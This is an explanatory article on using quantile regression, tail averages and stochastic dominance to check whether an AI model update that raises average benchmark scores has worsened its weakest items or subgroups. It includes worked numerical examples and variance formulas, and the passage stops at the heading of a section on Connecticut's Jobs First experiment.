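# Quantile regression for detecting lower-tail degradation behind average benchmark gains

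## Why an average score can rise while the weakest results get worse

Quantile regression estimates a chosen point in a distribution, such as its 10th percentile, whereas ordinary regression estimates the average. People who evaluate AI systems could use it to check a model update, including the replacement of a model with a compressed copy. Evaluators often compare only the two versions' average test scores, but a new version can score higher on average while doing worse on questions, tasks or groups of users that the old version already handled badly. Quantile regression can test for this directly because it can target the low end of the scores.

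Koenker and Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978, and Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, illustrated it with chief executives' pay, spending on food and infants' birthweight. Evaluators have not adopted its proposed use on model updates as settled practice. Similarly, *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes generalized linear mixed models (regressions that can separate a question's difficulty from a model's ability) as established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators.

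### Items, pass probabilities and averages

An evaluation set is a collection of test questions, prompts or tasks and a way of grading the responses. Each scored question, prompt or task is an item. Terms vary between laboratories. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for an item, "trial" for one attempt at an item, "grader" for the scoring logic and "evaluation suite" for the collection.

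Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer an item correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero doesn't fully remove this variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the same model's responses can still differ with the hardware, the software framework and the batch in which a request runs, because rounding errors accumulate differently. It therefore makes more sense to give each item a pass probability, which is the chance that a given model answers it correctly when asked again under the same settings. Anthropic gives the example of 90% on one task and 50% on another. An evaluator can estimate this probability by repeated sampling, which means asking the same model the same item K times and taking the share of correct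 answers.

The mean score is the average of the items' pass probabilities, so very different sets of probabilities can produce the same mean. NIST gives an example from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, where a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more from question to question. The table problems were therefore more divided between questions the models nearly always got right and questions they often got wrong, a difference the average doesn't show.

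### A constructed example

In this example, there are 100 items in ten blocks of ten, and the evaluator knows every pass probability exactly, so there is no sampling noise. The last column gives the paired change, which is an item's pass probability under the new version minus its probability under the old one.

| Block of ten items | Old version | New version | Paired change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .10 | −.20 |
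| 2 | .40 | .30 | −.10 |
| 3 | .50 | .55 | +.05 |
| 4 | .60 | .70 | +.10 |
| 5 | .70 | .80 | +.10 |
| 6 | .70 | .85 | +.15 |
| 7 | .80 | .90 | +.10 |
| 8 | .80 | .90 | +.10 |
| 9 | .90 | .95 | +.05 |
| 10 | .90 | .95 | +.05 |

The mean rises from .66 to .70. Over one run through the whole set, the expected number of correct answers rises by a total of seven in blocks 3 to 10 and falls by a total of three in blocks 1 and 2, so it goes from 66 to 70 overall.

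A quantile is found by sorting the scores from lowest to highest and counting up from the bottom. The quantile level, written τ (tau), is the share of scores at or below the quantile, so τ = 0.05 gives the 5th percentile. The fifth score from the bottom falls from .30 under the old version to .10 under the new one, and the fifteenth falls from .40 to .30. The 5th and 15th percentiles are easier to use here than the 10th, which lies on the border between two blocks, where any value from .30 to .40 would do for the old version. The score-quantile change is the new version's quantile minus the old version's. It is −.20 at the 5th percentile, −.10 at the 15th, and +.05 by the 25th. The lower tail, or low end of the distribution, has dropped while everything above it has moved up.

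A related measure is the tail average, the mean of the worst fraction q of the scores, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance and statistics. For the worst fifth of the items, it falls from .35 to .20. A tail average drops when the worst scores get worse, even when a single quantile does not. If block 1 had fallen to zero, the 15th percentile would still be .30, but the tail average would be .15.

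The mean is the right measure if every item matters equally and a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. In that case, the new version is better by four correct answers in a hundred. There is reason to look at the low end only if the gains and losses fall to different people, or if failures do more harm on the weakest items than elsewhere.

The example also shows why single answers are a poor substitute for pass probabilities. Suppose the evaluator runs each version once and the two runs are independent. On average, 14.5 items will go from right to wrong and 18.5 from wrong to right. But nine of the 14.5 apparent losses come from blocks 3 to 10, where every item improved.

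### What "tail degradation" can mean

People who say a model's tail got worse may mean that the low end of the score distribution fell, that some items lost a great deal, or that the score of some subgroup fell. A subgroup is a set of items that share a label, such as their language, topic or the identity they mention. In the table, the low end fell and twenty items lost ground, ten of them by .20. The table has no subgroup labels, so we can't tell from it whether any subgroup's score fell.

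American school tests are a real example, with pupils in place of benchmark items. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests representative samples of pupils across the country. According to NAEP's *2024 Mathematics Grades 4 & 8*, the average eighth-grade score did not change significantly between 2022 and 2024, but scores fell at the 10th and 25th percentiles and rose at the 75th and 90th. The shares of pupils below "Basic" and at or above "Proficient" both grew. Scores declined for Hispanic pupils, economically disadvantaged pupils, pupils with disabilities and English learners, both overall and at each group's 25th percentile.

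In fourth grade, by contrast, the average rose by 2 points while scores at the 10th and 25th percentiles did not change significantly, according to *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Mathematics Assessment* from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which administers the tests. The finding that low scores did not improve significantly is weaker than a finding that they fell, and an evaluator of AI models should make the same distinction.

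The eighth-grade results show how scores changed at the low end and within subgroups, but they can't show which pupils lost ground, because different children took the test in 2022 and 2024. Someone evaluating an AI model can compare results item by item, because both versions of the model can answer the same items.

That advantage is worth using, because two lists of scores don't determine the paired changes. In the table each block keeps its place in the ranking, so the score-quantile changes and the paired changes coincide. If block 1 instead rose to .95 and block 9 dropped to .10, with everything else as in the table, the new version would have the same hundred scores in a different order, so its mean and all its quantiles would be unchanged. The 5th percentile would still fall by .20, but the ten items in block 9 would lose .80 each.

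Items can also lose heavily when no quantile falls at all. Let block 1 rise from .30 to .90, let block 9 fall from .90 to .30, and let every other item gain .05. The mean again goes from .66 to .70. The 5th percentile stays at .30, the 15th rises from .40 to .45, and nothing higher up falls either. Yet ten items that used to pass nine times in ten now pass three times in ten. An analysis of score quantiles, however precise, would find nothing wrong with this update. (The opposite case is impossible: on a fixed set of items, a quantile of the true pass probabilities can fall only if some items lose.)

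A subgroup's result depends on which items belong to it. If 20 of the items in the table were in Portuguese and made up blocks 1 and 2, the Portuguese mean would drop from .35 to .20. If two of them came from each block, it would rise from .66 to .70, as the overall mean does. A subgroup's mean can also fall when the lower tail improves and no single item loses much. If blocks 9 and 10 were all legal questions and fell from .90 to .85 while the other eighty items gained .05, the overall mean would still rise to .69 and the 5th percentile to .35, and no item would lose more than .05.

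So the unit of analysis depends on the question. For the low end of the distribution, the unit is a single score, and the old and new scores can come from different items. For item losses, it is a pair of scores on one item. For subgroups, it is all the items under one label, so an evaluation with 5,000 items in eight languages has only eight language changes to examine. Subgroups are distinct from clusters, which are sets of items whose results are related because they share a passage, template or source. A particular cluster may not matter in itself, but clusters affect how much independent evidence the items provide.

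### Who needs which answer

The low end of the distribution matters most to someone who runs a service for a changing public. Tomorrow's requests will differ from today's, so the share of requests the model handles badly matters more than its results on particular old items. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that the two need different calculations. The same distinction applies to a 5th percentile, and an operator who wants to predict how well the model will serve the public needs the generalized version.

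The operator also has to inspect the lowest-scoring items. Anthropic advises that, with frontier models, a pass rate of zero over many trials most often means the task is broken, not that the agent is incapable. If ten items in a hundred are broken, the 5th percentile is zero under both versions, however the update affects the other ninety.

A developer deciding on a release may need all three answers, and common practice provides none of them. Kübler and colleagues study models that have been altered to run faster or more cheaply, for instance by quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. They note that most publications on such compression only give accuracy estimates. They recommend comparing the two versions item by item, which makes their test sensitive enough to attribute even a 0.3% drop in accuracy to real degradation. But the test only checks whether overall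 accuracy fell. In the constructed example overall accuracy rose, so the test would correctly report no drop even though a tenth of the items fell by .20.

Developers do miss tails. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a July 2026 public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that, before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where long-tail usage was substantially higher. This was a similar oversight, though it concerned how much people used the model rather than how well it answered.

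Some developers keep a separate set of items to guard against losses. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which start with a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which check that an agent still handles the tasks it used to and should have a pass rate near 100%. Regression evaluations test for losses on high-scoring items, which a low quantile ignores. For example, an item that falls from 1.00 to .80 would still rank well above the lowest fifth in the table's new version.

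Customers who must migrate have the strongest interest in losses on individual items, because they can't keep the old version. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026, after which requests to it fail. Both companies advise customers to test the replacement on their own work before the deadline. Customers need to know which requests got worse in time to rewrite those prompts or send them to another model. The average doesn't identify these requests, and Xu and Wu measured reliable losses on 4.4% to 8.3% of items in comparisons where the average had gone up. If the score on one critical request falls from .90 to .30, the customer has a broken product, even if the vendor's 5th percentile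 held steady.

Anyone responsible for how a system treats particular people needs the subgroup answer. A clinic that serves mostly Portuguese speakers, for example, needs the Portuguese score. Such figures are sometimes required by law. Under the EU's AI Act, part of which is reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk AI system must include, "when appropriate", its performance regarding the specific persons or groups on whom its operators intend to use it. An overall 5th percentile can't provide that figure because it doesn't identify whose items lie below it.

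## How quantile regression compares two model versions

Quantile regression finds a quantile by choosing the number that minimizes a certain total penalty. This method extends to formulas with several terms, so an evaluator can use it to estimate the 10th percentile score as a function of another variable, such as prompt length. Sorting the scores and counting up from the bottom doesn't work in this case because most lengths have only one or two items.

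### The check loss

Let a be a candidate for the quantile and let u be an item's score minus a. The penalty for that item is

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1{u < 0}),

where 1{u < 0} equals 1 if the score lies below the candidate and 0 otherwise. A score above the candidate costs τ times its distance, and a score below it costs 1 − τ times its distance. Statisticians call this the check loss, because its graph looks like a check mark. At τ = .50 both sides cost the same and the best candidate is the median. At τ = .15 a score below the candidate costs .85 per unit of distance and a score above it only .15, which pushes the best candidate towards the low end.

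Here are the totals for three candidates under each version in the 100-item example.

| Version | Candidate | Penalty from scores below | Penalty from scores above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | .30 | 0 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Old | **.40** | 0.85 | 4.05 | **4.90** |
| Old | .50 | 2.55 | 2.85 | 5.40 |
| New | .10 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| New | **.30** | 1.70 | 6.30 | **8.00** |
| New | .55 | 5.95 | 3.30 | 9.25 |

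The minimum is at .40 for the old version and .30 for the new one, the same 15th percentiles that sorting gives. No value between the listed candidates gives a lower total. For example, if the old version's candidate rises slightly above .40, the penalty for the twenty scores below it grows at a rate of 20 × .85 = 17, while the penalty for the eighty scores above it shrinks at a rate of 80 × .15 = 12, so the total goes up. If the candidate drops slightly below .40, the penalty for the ninety scores above it grows at a rate of 90 × .15 = 13.5, while the penalty for the ten scores below it shrinks at a rate of 10 × .85 = 8.5, so the total also goes up.

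*Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) shows that as the candidate value rises, the average penalty changes at a rate found by subtracting τ from the share of scores below the candidate. The penalty stops falling when that share reaches τ.

Koenker reports that Boscovich and Laplace fitted lines by minimising absolute errors in the 18th century, that Edgeworth improved the method in 1888, and that economists revived it in the 1950s, but that all of them worked with the median. Koenker and Bassett's *Regression Quantiles* (1978) extended the method to any τ and to any linear formula, by replacing the single candidate a with b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …. It also derived the estimates' large-sample distribution, which makes tests possible.

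A computer solves the problem by linear programming, the standard method for minimising a linear function under linear constraints. It splits each item's error into two non-negative parts, one above the fitted line and one below. The function it minimises is τ times the sum of the upper parts plus (1 − τ) times the sum of the lower parts. Close to a share τ of the items lie below the fitted line. The errors are not squared, so an item far below the line affects the fit no more than an item just below it.

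### What the version coefficient measures

To compare two versions, the evaluator stacks both sets of scores, adds a column called "version" that is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new, and fits

Q_τ(score | version) = α(τ) + β(τ) · version.

The left side is the τ-quantile of scores for a given version. The fitted value is α(τ) for the old version's rows and α(τ) + β(τ) for the new version's rows. The computer can therefore minimise the penalties for each version separately, and each minimum occurs at that version's ordinary sample quantile. This makes α(τ) the old version's quantile and β(τ) the change in the quantile from the old version to the new one. In the example, β(.15) is the −.10 found earlier, while an ordinary regression on the same 200 rows would give a single version coefficient of +.04.

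When version is the only regressor, its coefficient is the difference between the two versions' sample quantiles, which can be found by sorting each version's scores. Quantile regression adds to this comparison only when it also includes covariates such as language, prompt length or domain.

In many fields, researchers need covariates to make a comparison fair because the treated and untreated people differ. Comparing two model versions on the same items doesn't require covariates for this reason, because the mix of languages and lengths is identical for both. Koenker recounts the statistician David Freedman's argument that, when treatment is random, a badly specified covariate may do more harm than good. The argument is at least as strong when two versions answer the same items. It doesn't apply when an operator compares last month's traffic under the old version with this month's under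 the new one, because the requests may have changed too.

On a shared set of items, covariates can show where a drop occurred. Adding a language indicator and its product with "version" lets the regression estimate a separate change for each language. If every covariate is a category and the formula includes all their combinations, the regression again reduces to sorting the scores within each combination. It does more when it pools information across items, for example by assuming that the 10th percentile falls linearly with prompt length. That assumption is rarely exactly right, but Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004) proved in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure* that the fitted line is still the best linear approximation to the true quantile curve in a weighted least-squares sense. The weights are largest where many scores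 lie close to the quantile, so if few long prompts score near their 10th percentile, the line may fit long prompts badly.

### Conditional and overall quantiles

Covariates also change what β(τ) means. Suppose a set has 20 Portuguese and 80 English items, with these pass probabilities.

| Items | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Portuguese | .20 | .10 |
| 16 Portuguese | .40 | .50 |
| 16 English | .80 | .70 |
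| 64 English | .90 | .95 |

A quantile regression at τ = .10 on version alone gives β = +.10, because the tenth score from the bottom rises from .40 to .50. Add a language indicator and the same regression gives β = −.10. Both numbers are right. The Portuguese 10th percentile falls from .20 to .10 and the English one from .80 to .70, so the low end fell by .10 within each language. But the English items that lost ground score .70 or more and are nowhere near the overall lower tail, which consists of Portuguese items, most of which improved. (The very bottom did fall, so at τ = .02 both regressions would show a loss.)

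Ordinary regression on the same scores, by contrast, gives a version coefficient of +.028 with or without the language indicator. Borgen, Haupt and Wiborg (2026), in *A New Framework for Estimation of Unconditional Quantile Treatment Effects*, explain the difference with wages, noting that women who rank high among those with the same education don't necessarily rank high overall. In quantile regression, every added covariate changes the group within which an item counts as low. An evaluator who adds language, domain and length to get a cleaner estimate of the overall tail instead estimates the tail among items that share those characteristics.

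Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, proposed a method that keeps covariates but targets the overall quantile. They wanted to know, for instance, how a rise in the share of unionised workers would move a given percentile of everyone's wages. Applied to evaluation scores, the method would go as follows:

1. Pool the scores and find their overall τ-quantile, q.
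2. Estimate the density f at q, meaning how thickly the scores are packed there.
3. Replace each score with q + (τ − 1{score ≤ q})/f.
4. Run an ordinary least-squares regression of these new values on version, language and the other covariates.

The method works because the new values average to q, so whatever shifts their average also shifts the overall quantile. Each value depends only on whether the score is above the cut-off, so the regression in effect models which answers fall in the overall lower tail. Suppose the density f is .5, and 8% of the old version's scores and 12% of the new version's are at or below the pooled 10th percentile. The version coefficient is then −(.12 − .08)/.5 = −.08, a fall of 8 points on a 100-point scale. In the bilingual example, 20% of old scores and 4% of new ones are at or below the pooled cut-off of .40, so the coefficient is correctly positive. Its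 size would not be interpretable there, because scores concentrated at a few values have no density.

However, this coefficient describes the effect of a small change in the mix of versions. Borgen, Haupt and Wiborg (2022), in *Quantile regression estimands and models*, warn that researchers often misread it as the effect of full treatment. In one of their simulations, a third of the population receives a treatment that adds 4 units to each recipient's outcome. The overall 5th percentile rises by 0.8 and the 95th by 2.0, although the treated and untreated distributions differ by 4 at every quantile. The coefficient is appropriate for a vendor that routes 5% of its traffic to a new version. A full replacement raises the new version's share from 0% to 100%, so its effect on the overall tail is the difference between the two versions' scores at the same quantile.

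Borgen and colleagues' 2026 method is for data in which the treated and untreated units differ. It removes the part of the treatment variable that the covariates predict, then runs a quantile regression on what remains. If both model versions answer the same items, the covariates do not predict the version, so the method gives the same result as a regression without covariates. That simpler regression therefore already measures the change in the overall tail. The conditional model instead tests whether, among items of the same language and length, the weaker ones got worse.

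### How precise the estimate is

The items are a sample from some larger population, and another sample would give a different quantile. For n independent items with continuously distributed scores, the variance of a sample quantile is approximately

τ(1 − τ)/(n f²),

where f is the density of scores at the quantile. Take τ = .10, n = 500 and f = .5, which means that about 5% of items fall in any stretch of the scale .10 wide. On average, 50 items score below the true 10th percentile, and that count varies between samples with a standard deviation of 6.7. Dividing 6.7 by n × f = 250 turns the count into a distance on the score scale, .027 or 2.7 points. If scores are thin on the ground near the quantile, the same surplus of seven items moves the estimate much further.

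For two versions with separate sets of items, the variances add up. Koenker gives this version of the formula, and default software settings usually amount to the same thing, because they treat the 1,000 stacked rows as unrelated. But an item that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one. If the sample happens to contain too many hard items, both quantiles drop and part of the error cancels in the difference. The variance of the score-quantile change is therefore

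[τ(1 − τ)/f₀² + τ(1 − τ)/f₁² − 2(π − τ²)/(f₀f₁)]/n,

where f₀ and f₁ are the old and new densities and π is the share of items below both cut-offs. Babu and Rao's *Joint asymptotic distribution of marginal quantiles and quantile functions* supplies the general theory for several measurements on the same units. *Comparison of Quantile Regression Curves with Censored Data* (2023) derives the corresponding covariance for whole regression curves on paired samples.

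If the two versions' low scores were unrelated, π would be .10 × .10 = .01, or 5 items in 500, and the last term would be zero. If instead 30 items, or 6%, lie below both cut-offs and both densities are .5, ignoring the pairing gives a variance of .00144 and a standard error of 3.8 points. Including the covariance term lowers the variance by .0008 to .00064 and the standard error to 2.5 points. A measured fall of 7 points would then be significant at the usual 5% level, which it would not be if the pairing were ignored. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 5 points, the evaluator would need about 1,000 items with the pairing and 2,260 without it.

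Even the better figure is poor compared with the precision of an average. If paired changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean change over the same 500 items has a standard error of 0.9 points. An evaluation large enough to establish a small average gain may therefore be far too small to show whether the 10th percentile moved. The formula also assumes that each pass probability is known and that the items are independent. Items that share a passage or template need clustered standard errors.

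### The paired bootstrap and scores in steps

The density f is hard to estimate, and the bootstrap avoids the need for it by simulating new samples. The evaluator draws 500 items at random from the original 500, with replacement, and keeps each item's scores under both versions paired. The evaluator then computes the two quantiles and their difference, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval.

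Resampling must keep each pair of old and new scores together, because drawing them separately would bring back the larger standard error. *LIMO EEG*, which describes a toolbox for analysing brain recordings, follows the same rule when each person is measured twice, resampling people so that each person's pair stays intact.

Testing many quantile levels raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With nine deciles, each tested at the 5% level, that chance would be 37% if the tests were independent. Estimates at neighbouring deciles are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. To address this, *Emergence of perceptuomotor relationships during paleolithic stone toolmaking learning* applies Hochberg's correction for multiple tests in a before-and-after comparison of people learning to make stone tools, with bootstrapped intervals for the difference at each of nine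 deciles. Another option is a simultaneous band, which covers the true change at every τ at once with 95% probability. To build one from the bootstrap, the evaluator records the largest standardised error across all levels in each draw and uses the 95th percentile of those maxima in place of the usual 1.96. Angrist and colleagues found in US wage data that a wrong linear formula affected such joint inferences more than inferences about a single quantile.

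Estimated pass probabilities create a further difficulty because they are discrete. With ten answers per item, the only possible scores are 0, .1, .2 and so on up to 1. There is no density to put in the formula, and a sample quantile either stays the same or jumps by .1. In *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes*, Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues (2016) state that existing methods for bands over many quantiles fail on such data, and give test scores based on a finite number of questions as an example. Some researchers add a little random noise to smooth the steps between scores, but this changes the quantity they estimate.

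Chernozhukov and colleagues start instead from the share of items at or below each possible score, an approach that works even when scores are discrete. They put a simultaneous band around those shares and invert it to get a range for each percentile. Suppose the band for the old version puts the share of items scoring .2 or less at no more than 9%, the share scoring .3 or less between 6% and 13%, and the share scoring .4 or less between 11% and 20%. The 10th percentile must then be .3 or .4. If the same procedure gives .2 or .3 for the new version, the change is between −.2 and 0, and the evaluator can't rule out no change. These ranges for the difference can be wider than necessary, though in most of the paper's simulations they were not. The method ignores pairing when it subtracts one band from the other, so it may lose some of the precision gained by testing both versions on the same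 items.

### Crossing curves and sparse tails

A 10th percentile can't exceed a 20th percentile, but a regression with covariates can predict that it does. The software fits each τ separately, and two straight lines with different slopes eventually cross. In *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007) attribute this to sampling error and to a linear formula that doesn't suit the data. They correct it by sorting the predictions. If the model predicts a 5th, 10th and 15th percentile of .32, .28 and .35 for long Portuguese prompts, the sorted values are .28, .32 and .35. They proved that the sorted curve is closer to the true one than the original, and the standard quantile regression package for R includes the procedure. If the formula is the cause, they recommend a richer set of terms. Quantile regression on version alone can't produce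 crossings, because its estimates are just percentiles of each version's sorted scores.

The model can also predict a pass probability below 0 or above 1. To prevent this, an evaluator can slightly adjust scores of exactly 0 or 1, fit the model to the log-odds of the scores, and convert the predictions back to probabilities. The converted predictions are still quantiles because the quantile of a transformed score is the transform of the quantile, which isn't true of means.

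Lack of data is harder to fix. With 500 items and τ = .01, only five items lie below the cut-off, and the normal approximation behind the standard error fails. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, review alternatives based on extreme-value theory, which describes the smallest or largest values in a sample and is more accurate in the tails. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) tests both approaches in simulations with 500 observations and seven coefficients. At extreme quantiles, conventional 90% intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and they did worst with heavy tails. The extreme-value intervals contained it close to 90% of the time.

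As a rule of thumb, the same paper suggests distrusting the normal approximation if τ times the sample size, divided by the number of coefficients, is below about 15 to 20, or below 30 to be cautious. If 500 items are split evenly among five languages, each language has 100 items, and only ten of them lie below its 10th percentile. A language with 2% of the 500 items has only ten items, one of them below the cut-off. Extreme-value methods won't necessarily help with such small groups, because they assume that the tail thins out in a regular way. An evaluation set with 30 broken items violates that assumption, since it has 30 scores of exactly zero.

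### Tail averages and stochastic dominance

The tail average uses all the scores below the quantile. Computing it takes little extra work after the regression, because the average of the worst fraction τ of scores equals the mean score minus the smallest average check loss divided by τ. At τ = .15, that is .66 − .049/.15 = .33 for the old version and .70 − .080/.15 = .17 for the new one. Averaging the lowest fifteen scores directly gives the same answers. The paired bootstrap works for changes in the tail average as well as changes in a quantile.

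Stochastic dominance, which economists use to rank distributions of risky outcomes, compares the two versions at every τ or every tail fraction. The new version has first-order dominance over the old one if no quantile falls, that is, if β(τ) is zero or positive at every τ. It has second-order dominance if no tail average falls at any fraction. Second-order dominance is the weaker condition, but it still guarantees that the mean hasn't dropped, because the worst 100% is the whole set. Anyone who prefers higher scores would choose a version with first-order dominance. Second-order dominance is enough for anyone who is also risk-averse, meaning they value a gain at the bottom more than an equal gain at the top.

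In the 100-item example, neither version dominates the other by either standard, because the new version has a higher mean but does worse at the low end. The two standards would give different results if blocks 1 and 2 both moved to .38 and the other blocks kept their gains. The 15th percentile would drop from .40 to .38, which rules out first-order dominance, but every tail average would rise because the gain on the ten worst items outweighs the loss on the next ten.

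If a simultaneous confidence band for β(τ) lies entirely below zero at even one τ, the evaluator can reject the claim that no quantile fell. Showing that no quantile fell takes much more evidence, because a band that includes zero is compatible with a small fall. β(τ) describes how the items that started at the τ-quantile changed only if items keep their ranks from one version to the next.

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024), Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues brought second-order dominance to language models. Earlier software for comparing machine-learning models had tested an approximate first-order version. Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic metrics into one score per answer and ranked twelve models on 5,000 instructions. Flan-T5 came close to last in nearly all of their rankings but sixth by mean win rate, which public leaderboards commonly used. Mean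 win rate counts how often a model wins but does not measure how badly it loses. In a second test, five models completed roughly 20,000 prompts, ten times each, and the researchers scored the completions for toxicity. The first-order and second-order rankings mostly agreed on this test, and larger Llama 2 models were more toxic than smaller ones.

Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so Nitsure and colleagues relaxed it. To compute their violation ratio, they square the gap between the two models' quantile curves at every level, add up the squares, and take the share of the total that comes from levels where the supposedly better model is worse. A ratio of zero means full dominance. When there are only two models, their threshold-free ranking puts first the one with a ratio below one half.

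That relaxation is too lenient for checking an update. In the 100-item example, the squared falls in blocks 1 and 2 sum to .05 and the squared gains in the other eight sum to .07, so the new version's ratio is .05/.12, or .42. The second-order ratio, computed the same way from running totals of the quantiles, is .38. Both are below one half, so the threshold-free rule would rank the new version first even by the risk-averse standard, although the tail average falls for every fraction up to the worst half. The new version would fail a strict threshold such as .25, one of three that Nitsure and colleagues tried. Their theorem for comparing two models also adds the two variances as if the models had answered separate sets of prompts, omitting the covariance term needed when both answer the same set.

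In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) later extended the first-order test to several metrics at once. Their version accounts for how the metrics vary together instead of merging them into one score. *SHARP* (2026) uses only the tail average. It gives each model a cumulative risk value on every prompt, where higher is worse, and its main safety measure for comparing models is the mean of these values over the worst 5% of prompts.

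## Lower quantiles and individual losses: theory and a welfare experiment

A fall in a low quantile doesn't show which items' scores fell or by how much, because comparing quantiles doesn't match each item's old score to its new one.

### What two lists of scores leave open

In the 100-item example, the worst paired change was −.20 when every block kept its rank and −.80 when block 1 went to .95 and block 9 to .10. No other pairing of the old and new scores can put the worst change outside this range. The old scores run from .30 to .90 and ten of the new scores are .10, so any item that drops to .10 must have lost between .20 and .80.

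The number of items that lost is just as uncertain. At least ten did, because ten new scores lie below every old one. At most sixty could have, because only sixty new scores lie below .90, the highest old score. Here are four ways to pair the same two lists.

| Pairing | Change in mean | Change in 5th percentile score | 5th percentile of paired changes | Items that lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every block keeps its rank | +.04 | −.20 | −.20 | 20 |
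| Block 1 goes to .95, block 9 to .10 | +.04 | −.20 | −.80 | 20 |
| Fewest losers | +.04 | −.20 | −.30 | 10 |
| Most losers | +.04 | −.20 | −.20 | 60 |

The number of losers is smallest when the .40 block falls to .10, the .30 block is unchanged and every other block rises. It is largest when six of the ten blocks fall (.30 to .10, .40 to .30, .60 to .55, one .80 to .70, and the two at .90 to .80 and .85) and the other four rise to .90 or .95. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, warn more generally that a treatment can have a positive average effect and still harm most of the population.

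No quantile fell in the earlier swap of a .30 block with a .90 block. If the other eighty items had stayed the same instead of gaining .05, the two lists would have been identical. A quantile regression on version would have given a coefficient of zero at every τ, even though a tenth of the items lost 60 points.

The table's third and fourth columns differ in whether the quantile is taken before or after subtracting. The score-quantile change is the difference between the τ-quantiles of the two score lists, while the τ-quantile of the paired changes is calculated from the item-by-item differences. The two methods give the same result for means, but usually not for quantiles, where the results can even have opposite signs. In the pairing with sixty losers, the median score rises by at least .10 while the median paired change is −.05.

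*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) cites a standard result that the average squared difference between two quantile curves can't exceed the average squared individual effect. In the 100-item example, the root-mean-square difference between the quantile curves is 11 points whether or not items keep their ranks. The root-mean-square change in the items themselves is also 11 points if ranks hold, but 34 if blocks 1 and 9 trade places as above. By this measure, comparing quantiles can understate how much an update changed the items but can't overstate it.

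### Rank preservation

Analysts who read a quantile difference as the effect on particular units are assuming rank preservation, also called rank invariance. Under this assumption each unit holds the same rank under both treatments, so the item with the fifteenth-lowest score under the old version also has the fifteenth-lowest under the new one. Its new score is then

y_new = Q_new(F_old(y_old)),

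where F_old(y_old) is the item's rank under the old version, expressed as a share, and Q_new gives the new score at that rank. The score-quantile change at τ equals the change for the items at that rank.

Even so, the change in a score quantile needn't equal the same quantile of the paired changes. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes the two as equal under perfect rank correlation, but *Quantile treatment effects revisited* (Sinning, 2023) adds a second condition, that the quantile differences increase from the bottom of the distribution to the top. The 100-item example doesn't meet this condition, because the middle of the score distribution gained more than the top did. As a result, its 55th percentile score rises by .15, whereas the 55th percentile of its paired changes is .10.

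*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* also treats the rank assumption as generally untestable, but background information about the units makes a test possible. If ranks hold, people who share a characteristic should have the same distribution of ranks under either treatment. For example, if pupils from poor homes make up 30% of the lowest-scoring tenth in large classes, they should also make up 30% of the lowest-scoring tenth in small classes. Frandsen and Lefgren (2018), in *Testing Rank Similarity*, applied such a test to Tennessee's STAR experiment on class size and found systematic shifts in rank that could be statistically and economically important. Dong and Shen (2015), in *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*, developed tests that also work when treatment isn't randomly assigned. Passing such a test is only weak evidence that ranks hold, since two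 pupils with the same background can swap ranks without affecting the result.

### One treatment per person, two versions per item

Researchers who run human trials need the rank assumption because each person receives only one treatment, so nobody sees what a treated person's outcome would have been without it. A randomized trial gives outcomes for two separate groups, and researchers can't pair them up even with more data. In *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, Clements, Heckman and Smith showed that even an ideal experiment generally identifies only the mean effect, not the median effect or the distribution of effects. Statisticians can compute bounds, like the range of ten to sixty losers above, but Sinning notes that they are often too wide to be informative.

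An evaluator who gives the same items to both versions of an AI model, in separate sessions, can estimate the distribution of paired changes directly, without assuming anything about ranks. The estimates still need repeated sampling, because noise in the pass probabilities makes paired changes look more spread out than they are. Pairing also requires access to both versions. A company that randomly sends each live request to one version or the other and records the user's reaction has two unpaired lists again, as does a customer whose vendor retired the old version before anyone saved its item-level results.

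Whether the pairing matters depends on the decision. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* argues that a policymaker who must give everyone the same treatment should care only about the two separate distributions, except in cases such as legal settings, where the effects on individuals are what matter. The argument applies to a vendor that will serve one version to everybody and treats requests as interchangeable, but not to a customer who can keep both versions running and send each request to the better one. In the 100-item example, that customer would average .73 if blocks kept their ranks and .79 if blocks 1 and 9 traded places, even though each version's list of scores is the same in both cases.

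### Connecticut's Jobs First experiment

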